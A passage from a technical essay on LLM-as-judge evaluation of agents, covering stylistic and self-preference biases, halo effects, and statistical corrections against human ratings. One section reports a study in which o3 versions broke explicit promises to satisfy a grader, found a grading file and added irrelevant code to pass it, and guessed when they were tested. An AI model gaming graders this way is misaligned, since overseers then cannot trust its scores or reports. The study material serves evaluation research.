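Confident wording has a less consistent effect. *Style over Substance?* (2026) produced a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Six models reviewed these and the originals. All six scored the hedged versions significantly lower than the originals. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions higher than the originals, two other models showed no significant difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them lower. Since these last two scored both rewrites lower, something else about the rewriting, and not just the hedging, may have affected their scores.

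A hedge can also change what a sentence claims. "The fare is $240" is a stronger statement than "the fare appears to be $240", and if the tool result is garbled, an honest answer would use the weaker one. An experiment on style therefore needs a check that the content stayed the same. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) rewrote research ideas in different styles, and two annotators compared 320 pairs and confirmed that the rewrites mostly preserved the substance.

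The closest evidence for agents is that Advani's judges favored confident closing messages. Such a judge would favor an agent that hides its uncertainty.

### The judge's own output

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that judges prefer their own text because they recognize it. They fine-tuned two models to be better or worse at recognizing their own text and measured how the models' preference for it changed. Other researchers have suggested that judges favor familiar text, meaning text they find easy to predict. The difficulty with both explanations is that a model's own answers might really be better than the alternatives.

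Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, got around this by using criteria that software can check, such as whether a program passes a test. Twelve models judged one another's outputs. The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of other families' failures that the judge passes}}$$

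An $R$ of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, $R$ was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right, so its ratio compares small numbers and sounds worse than it is. The ratio was also high partly because GPT-5's own mistakes were hard to spot. Among outputs of similar difficulty, it was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and zero in the easiest. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most judges' ratios did not differ significantly from 1.

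Self-preference also appeared in medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after correction for its general strictness, while the Llama models didn't favor themselves. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. If this carries over to agents, it would affect helpfulness scores more than faithfulness scores.

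Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed wording as a factor in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. When selections had no labels saying which model made them, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. But when the prompt described a selection as the judge's own, its average rating was about 0.4 points higher than when the prompt attributed the same selection to another model. This happened whether or not the label was true.

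These results are compatible if the preference depends on the text. A judge may recognize its own phrasing, or it may miss an error in a program for the same reason it made the error. The second explanation doesn't require favoritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests a related explanation by comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats a similarly capable model's wrong answers to the same questions. According to Chae and colleagues, that study attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

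Judges can also favor answers from related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight unlabeled answers to medical questions. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Both groups ranked the same answers, so quality can't explain the gap, although judges from one family may share ideas about what makes a good answer. Removing the rubric left 91.5% of answer pairs in the same order.

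Newer judges don't clearly show less self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that the more capable ones showed no less self-preference and sometimes more. *Grading Needs a Rubric*, however, found no self-preference in a small test of two recent models that graded with a rubric. One of them, 5.6 Luna, gave an average score of 0.874 to its own answers and 0.886 to Claude Sonnet 5's.

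Developers can easily miss this problem. Strands uses a Claude model as its judge by default, so an agent built on Claude gets a judge from its own family unless the developer changes the setting. Removing model names from the trace before the judge reads it also makes sense, because a name alone can change the score.

### Spillover between helpfulness and faithfulness

A good impression of one quality can raise the rating of another. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Edward Thorndike described it in human ratings in 1920. A judge might rate a friendly, well-organized reply as better supported by the history than it is.

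Good agents tend to do well on both helpfulness and faithfulness, so a correlation between the two scores doesn't prove that one quality is affecting the judge's score for the other. The usual test is to compare the judge's ratings with human ratings of the same answers. If the two scores correlate more strongly in the judge's ratings, the judge probably isn't separating the qualities properly.

This comparison needs a correction, because random error weakens correlations and people's ratings may contain more of it. With $r$ for the observed correlation and $\rho_H$ and $\rho_F$ for the reliabilities of the helpfulness and faithfulness ratings, the corrected correlation is:

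$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_H\,\rho_F}}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 for the judge and 0.4 for people. If the reliability of the ratings is 0.9 for the judge and 0.6 for people, correcting for it gives a correlation of 0.67 for both, and the difference that looked like spillover disappears.

Sunkavalli shows that comparisons of the halo effect in judge models and people can depend on which essays and qualities each group rates. The judges rated five qualities of each essay, and the study measured the halo effect as the correlation that remained between those ratings after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the judge's strictness. The average was 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained human raters, but the people had rated other essays on other qualities. When both groups rated the same qualities of the same essays, the judges' medians were 0.19 and 0.37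 on two sets of essays, and people scored between 0.36 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges have the larger halo effect.

People's ratings are also an imperfect standard, since the raters in *GAUGE* seemed to record one general impression. A judge could match the correlations in people's scores and still confuse the two qualities as much as people do.

Changing one quality on purpose avoids this problem. The password replies from earlier would work well, because adding unsupported tips should raise helpfulness and lower faithfulness. If the tips raise both scores, the reply's helpfulness is affecting the judge's faithfulness score.

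The simplest remedy is to rate each quality in a separate call to the judge. In Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper models, this reduced the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one call per criterion for the same reason. Bedrock and Strands have separate judges for helpfulness and faithfulness, so the risk is greatest with custom rubrics that score both in one call. Separate calls can't prevent all spillover, because the polish of a reply can still affect both scores.

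### When the score becomes the target

All of these influences matter more once developers start to optimize for the score. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the one with the highest average helpfulness. Across the versions, true quality has a standard deviation of 0.03, the judge's taste for length and style adds another 0.03, and random error adds 0.02. If the three are independent and roughly normal, the share of the winner's lead that is real is:

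$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2} = \frac{9}{9 + 9 + 4} \approx 41\%$$

The winner will score about 0.088 above the average version. Better quality accounts for 0.036 of this, length and style for another 0.036, and luck for 0.016. Scoring the winner again on a new run will remove the luck but not the gain from length and style, which will look just like an improvement.

Training a model against a judge does the same thing on a much larger scale, because training can find answers no developer would think to write. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make this worse when the judge comes from the same family as the model, though they haven't tested it.

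None of this requires the agent to know that a judge exists, but a model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this on versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A grader is supposed to reward what the developers want, so a model that does what its developers want normally behaves the same way as one that does what the grader rewards. The researchers therefore had to separate the two.

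Researchers made two copies of each version of the model and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
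|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The version from late in training mostly did what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, while preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, beliefs about the grader shifted behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

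These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe a released product, and the grader wasn't a helpfulness judge. Still, the result is bad news for anyone who trains an agent on a judge's scores and then evaluates it with the same judge. An agent that has learned what the judge rewards will score well on what the judge checks, but the score is little evidence of how the agent behaves elsewhere.

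### Panels, length controls, hidden criteria and human samples

The most common remedy for self-preference is a panel of different judges. In 2024 Pat Verga and colleagues found that a panel of smaller, varied models agreed better with people than a single large judge did, showed less self-preference and cost less. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The judges' quality mattered more than their variety. Dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed also helped.

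A panel can't remove an error that its members share. If the systematic errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, and each judge's error has variance $\sigma_b^2$, the variance of the average error of $m$ judges is:

$$\sigma_b^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, averaging five of them reduces the variance by 40%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. These figures don't account for a bias that all the judges share. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 judges were stricter than the human scores, and the average of all 12 was still 88 points below the human scores.

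Agreement among a panel of judge models is weak evidence that their scores are right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that on subjective rubrics, judge models scored similarly to one another but differently from human raters, although they came much closer to people on a more objective rubric. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with one another but not with people. Helpfulness is therefore probably harder for a panel to score correctly than faithfulness.

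Length is easier to control. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) asked four models for summaries of a set length. The best model got 60% of its first drafts within 10% of the target, and the worst got 7%. Software then sent drafts back for revision until they fit. Before this step, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and winners were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losers. Afterwards, the longer summary won about 57%, and the average gap was about one word.

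Replies to real users vary in length for good reasons, so a statistical correction is more practical than forcing them all to the same length. The length-controlled win rate, introduced in 2024, estimates how much of a model's success comes from length and removes that part. This can also remove real quality. Four steps for resetting a password take more words than "use the login page", and users need the steps. I would be wary of any single corrected number. It is safer to report the average length next to the score, so that a rise in both prompts someone to read the replies.

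A second, hidden rubric can help detect this kind of optimization. The developer tunes the agent against the first rubric and uses the second only for occasional checks, preferably with a different judge model. If the first score rises and the second doesn't, the agent has probably adapted to the first judge. The second rubric loses its value if the developer consults it after every change, because the developer is then tuning the agent to that rubric too.

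The criteria also have to be hidden well enough that the model can't find or guess them. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model found a grading file in its working environment and added irrelevant code to satisfy it. In others, models guessed that they were being tested and chose the answer they predicted the evaluator would prefer. Hiding the rubric also doesn't help against a bias that both judges share, such as favoring confident wording.

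The remaining option is human ratings, which must be collected again after tuning because tuning changes the answers. A judge may have agreed well with people on 70-word replies, but that is little evidence of its accuracy after tuning has raised the average to 300 words. The sample should come from the tuned agent, and the raters should check claims against the tool results, since people who only read the replies can be misled by the same polished writing that misleads the judge.

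## How can a judge's scores be checked against human ratings and corrected?

The usual way to check a judge is to compare its scores with human ratings of the same answers, but most papers that use a judge model don't report doing this. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers on text generation at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 679 papers that used a judge model, 254 (37.4%) compared it with human ratings. Another 179 collected both kinds of rating but didn't compare them. The figure of under 8% that Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite from this study is the share of all 3,334 papers, most of which used no judge. These counts are approximate, since people who checked 90 of the papers agreed with the language model on 88.9%.

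A judge that passes such a check on one quality can still fail on another. In the 70 papers that people read in full, Yang and colleagues found that judges' scores had moderately high correlations with human ratings for overall quality, but correlations near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 medical studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and also found that agreement with experts varied a lot between tasks. A developer therefore needs separate human ratings for helpfulness and faithfulness.

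### When most answers pass

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 50 contain fabrications, and the judge flags 40 of these along with 95 sound answers. If people have labeled all 1,000 correctly, the judge's verdicts match their labels on 895 answers. A judge that passes every answer would match on 950, even though it catches no fabrications.

| Measure | The judge | A judge that passes everything |
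|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 89.5% | 95.0% |
| PABAK | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0 |

Of these four measures, only kappa ranks the useless judge last. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa) equals 2 × raw agreement − 1, so it always ranks judges in the same order as raw agreement. AC1's estimate of chance agreement stays low when one label dominates.

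Some researchers prefer these two measures for this kind of data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and kappa can then be very low even when raters agree on nearly everything. If two people each flag a different one of 100 answers, they agree on 98 of them but have a kappa of about −0.01. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected figures for a similar reason.

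The objection is fair, but the low kappa in this example does reflect a gap in the evidence. The two people have shown that they can pass sound answers, but not yet that they can recognize a fabrication. The best remedy is to put more fabrications in the sample.

Raw agreement is much higher than kappa in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for each. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51.

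Kappa also depends on the share of answers that contain fabrications. If half of the 1,000 answers did, the same judge's kappa would be 0.70 instead of 0.39, with no change in its sensitivity or specificity.

### Which figures to report

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that many common statistics duplicate each other. For yes/no verdicts, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation are all equal, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence.

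Comparing kappa with phi shows whether the judge and people flag different shares of the answers. Kappa is never further from zero than phi, and the two are equal only when the shares are the same. In the example, phi is 0.45 and kappa is 0.39, because the judge flags 13.5% of the answers and people flag 5%.

Both statistics stay the same if the number of misses and the number of false alarms are swapped, so neither can be used to tell whether a judge is strict or lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing the full table of counts, or at least precision and recall (another name for sensitivity). The correlations are no longer identical on scales with several ordered labels, such as those for helpfulness and faithfulness. For these scales, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a weighted kappa or a similar measure.

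They also advise reporting how answers that could not be rated were handled, which matters for faithfulness because some turns have no source to check the answer against. In their example, a judge and a person rate 100 answers, and either can reply "cannot assess". The two agree on 71% of the remaining answers if the researcher drops every case with that reply, on 70% of all answers if it counts as a fail, and on 60% if it counts as a third label.

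With a checklist, the measured agreement between judge and humans also depends on how the items are combined. If a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on a common, easy criterion, such as opening hours, and 0.2 on a rare, hard one, such as refund conditions, the average is 0.55, but pooling all the verdicts gives about 0.85. Someone who sees only the pooled figure could miss the judge's poor performance on refund conditions.

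### When judges agree with each other

Agreement between judge models is much cheaper to measure than agreement with people, but it can't show that the judges are right. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had three judge models from different companies rate answers to questions from Reddit. The judges agreed closely on faithfulness (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.853), which meant how well an answer reflected the replies Reddit users posted. The researchers didn't compare the ratings with human ones.

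The test set probably made agreement easier. Half of the 10,000 items deliberately paired a question with an answer written for a different one. The judges gave these mismatches an average of 1.1 to 1.2 out of 5, compared with 2.9 to 3.2 for the genuine answers. Three judges that could only tell whether an answer was on topic would still agree on much of this set.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) compared its judge with two people on yes/no decisions about a type of memory error in twelve cases. The two people agreed with each other on 83.3% of the decisions, but the judge agreed with one of them on only 58.3% and with the other on 41.7%. With so few cases, these percentages are rough.

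A developer who uses a panel of judges and has human labels could easily count the errors the judges share. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), for example, defines a "unanimous error" as a case where its five best judges all give the same verdict and the human label differs.

### How well do people agree?

People also disagree with each other, so the developer should have at least two people rate the same answers independently. The human raters in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study had an alpha of 0.86 when rating a sentence's sentiment but only 0.68 when rating its toxicity. An agreement of 0.7 between a judge and human raters would therefore be disappointing for sentiment but good for toxicity.

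A judge can agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other. If two people are each right on 90% of yes/no items and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with each other on 82% of items, while a judge that was always right would agree with each of them on 90%. In Sethi and colleagues' study, the judge matched its human annotator slightly better (a kappa of 0.89) than people had matched each other in an earlier round (0.877), but the sample was too small for the difference to mean much.

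*Judge's Verdict* (2025) turns this comparison into an acceptance rule. It counts a judge as humanlike if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. The judges that passed had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Two ratings can differ without either being wrong. In the earlier example, an agent tells a user they will land in time for dinner. If the rubric doesn't specify how much inference it allows, a careful rater could find both "faithful" and "unfaithful" reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such a rater has to pick one.

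If 65% of raters pick "faithful" and 35% pick "unfaithful", they may all be certain and simply disagree. But the same split could arise in other ways. For example, if 50% accept only "faithful", 20% accept only "unfaithful", and 30% accept both and choose at random, then 80% would accept "faithful". Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' single choices are not enough to determine which labels they would accept, unless the instructions settle every case where a rater could accept both.

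Checking only whether a judge picks the same label as a person can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. The two might both accept either label but habitually pick different ones, and the usual method counts this as disagreement. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, that method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by a method that allows for several reasonable ratings. In a toxicity task, it would have ranked the best judge second worst. But the datasets contained only people's single choices, so the 31% is a worst case that depends on assumptions about how often people would have accepted a second rating.

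The easiest fix is to add a rule or a "maybe" label to the rubric for cases where both ratings are reasonable. If that isn't possible, raters can mark every rating they would accept, and the developer can compare how often people and the judge accept each one. When a dataset already has single ratings, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both a single rating and all acceptable ratings on 100 items was enough to recover most of the benefit.

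### From sample to labels

The developer first needs a sample with answers from every score level, because a random sample contains few failures. If 5% of answers contain fabrications, 200 random answers will include only about ten. Sampling by score finds more of them, but the developer then has to weight the results by how common each score is among all answers.

Suppose people label 100 answers that the judge flagged and 100 that it passed, and find fabrications in 30 and 1 of them. The judge seems to have caught 30 of 31, a sensitivity of 0.97. But flagged answers make up half of the sample and only 13.5% of the traffic:

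$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{0.135 \times 0.30}{0.135 \times 0.30 + 0.865 \times 0.01} \approx 0.82$$

This estimate depends heavily on the one fabrication among the passed answers. It would be 1.0 with none and 0.70 with two. Labeling many more passed answers is therefore worthwhile, even though nearly all of them will be fine.

The raters shouldn't see the judge's score or explanation, which could influence them. They should have the same evidence as the judge, including tool results and tool descriptions, so that any disagreement comes from how the two interpret it. If that evidence might be incomplete, a second, smaller check using the full logs can reveal what both are missing.

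Two people should rate each answer, and a third should settle disagreements. Turns from the same conversation aren't independent, because a judge that misreads a refund policy will probably misread it again in the next turn. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend resampling groups of related verdicts together when calculating margins of error, which for an agent means resampling whole conversations.

### Choosing the pass threshold

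With these labels, the developer can count the misses and false alarms at each threshold and add up their cost. Suppose a false alarm costs a dollar of someone's time. The counts in this table are invented, but the third row matches the judge from the earlier example.

| Score needed to pass | Fabrications missed per 1,000 answers | False alarms | Cost at $5 per miss | Cost at $20 per miss | Cost at $100 per miss |
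|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30 | 10 | $160 | $610 | $3,010 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | **$130** | $430 | $2,030 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 95 | $145 | **$295** | $1,095 |
| 1 | 2 | 380 | $390 | $420 | **$580** |

The default threshold of 0.5 in Strands would be the cheapest choice for an agent that gives casual travel tips. The developer of an agent that handles refunds, where missing a bad answer might cost $100, should review every answer that gets less than a perfect score.

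The threshold that performs best on a set of labels does so partly by chance, so the developer should choose it on one half of the labels and measure its sensitivity and specificity on the other. The developer should repeat the whole check whenever the judge model, the rubric or the agent changes.

### Correcting a rate

The judge in the example flags 13.5% of answers when only 5% contain fabrications. Its flags consist of real fabrications that it catches and sound answers that it wrongly flags. If $f$ is the flagged rate and $\pi$ the true rate:

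$$f = \pi \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \pi)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\pi = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, this is $0.035 / 0.7$, or 5%. But if the specificity is really 0.88, the true rate is $0.015 / 0.68$, or about 2.2%, and if it is 0.92, the true rate is about 7.6%. An error of two percentage points in the specificity can therefore make the estimate more than double the true rate.

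Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out some small adjustments, the standard error is:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{s_1 + s_0 - 1}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\pi^2 s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here $s_1$ is the sensitivity and $s_0$ is the specificity. The judge has scored $n$ answers. To measure the judge's accuracy, people have labeled $m_0$ answers as sound and $m_1$ as fabricated. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

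With 1,000 scored answers and 100 human labels each for sound and fabricated answers, the margin is 8.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be between 0% and nearly 14%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, so more labels on sound answers help the most. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. Even with 1,000 labels on sound answers, 100 on fabricated ones and 10,000 scored answers, the margin is still 2.8 points.

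In this example, it would be better to estimate the fabrication rate without the judge. If people label 200 random answers and count the fabrications, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and with 1,100 answers it is 1.3. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only if it is accurate enough, and the required accuracy is high when failures are rare. If the judge had a specificity of 0.99 and scored many answers, 200 human labels (160 on sound answers, 40 on fabricated ones) would reduce the margin to about 2 points. The judge from the example can still help reviewers find individual fabrications, but the correction doesn't show which of its flags are wrong.

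The correction's main advantage is that it can still give the right estimate when the fabrication rate changes. Suppose last month's labels showed fabrications in 30% of flagged answers and 1.2% of passed ones. This month the agent gets worse and fabricates in 20% of its answers, so the judge flags 24%. Applying last month's percentages to the new flags gives an estimate of only 8%, while the correction gives the right figure of 20%. It works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they won't if the new fabrications are subtler than the old ones.

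### Correcting an average score

Helpfulness scores are averages on a scale, so they need a different method. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's average over many answers and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a small sample. If $J_i$ is the judge's score on answer $i$ and $Y_j$ the human rating of answer $j$:

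$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - J_j)$$

The first sum covers the $N$ answers that only the judge has scored, and the second covers the $n$ answers that people have rated too. The 95% confidence interval is:

$$\hat{\mu} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_J^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-J}^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the judge gives 10,000 replies an average helpfulness of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On another 200 replies, people's ratings are 0.07 lower than the judge's on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The corrected average is 0.73, with a margin of error of 0.02. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average of the 200 human ratings alone would have a margin of error of 0.035, and matching the corrected average's margin would take about 540 human ratings.

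These figures imply a correlation of 0.8 between the judge's scores and the human ratings. At a correlation of 0.4, the differences would vary as much as the human ratings, and the judge would add nothing. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 for fluency and coherence. A later version of the method gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative, which would still reduce the variance by about 16% at that correlation.

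The answers that people rate must be a random sample of the answers the developer wants to measure, or the developer must reweight the rated answers. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased when these two sets of answers differ. This is another reason to collect new ratings after tuning the agent.

### May the judge replace a person?

In 2025 Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test to decide whether a judge can replace human raters. It needs at least three people who have rated the same answers. The developer leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each answer, whether the judge's rating or that person's is closer to the others' ratings, counting ties for both.

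Suppose the judge is at least as close as Anna on 85 of 100 answers, and Anna is at least as close as the judge on 90, so Anna is ahead by five percentage points. The test allows the judge to be slightly worse than a person because the judge is much cheaper, and the allowance is larger for experts than for crowd workers. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge is within the limit, but 100 answers are too few to rule out luck. With an allowance of 20 points, it passes comfortably. The developer repeats the comparison for each person, and the judge passes overall if it passes against at least half of them after a correction for running several tests.

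Like raw agreement, the test can mislead when failures are rare. If 95 of the 100 answers are sound and all three people label everything correctly, a judge that passes every answer ties with them on 95 and loses on only five. With an allowance of 10 points, this judge would pass the test even though it catches no failures. A developer should run the test on a sample with plenty of failures and also check the judge's sensitivity.

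### Errors that no correction removes

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. If the raters read only the replies and miss half of the 50 fabrications, the corrected rate will approach 2.5%, and more labels from the same raters will only make that wrong figure more precise. This risk is realistic, since the three annotators in Gurram's study accepted plausible results from agents that had run no tool. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a position paper that draws on measurement theory, questions whether judge models can substitute for human judgment at all.

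A rubric can also define the wrong property. When an agent leaves out that a fare is non-refundable, the judge and the raters can agree perfectly that the answer is faithful. If a judge were corrected to match the helpfulness ratings in *GAUGE*, its scores would still not indicate whether the agent had completed the task. Finding such a problem requires evidence from outside the rating process, which could come from checking the booking system or calling the customer.
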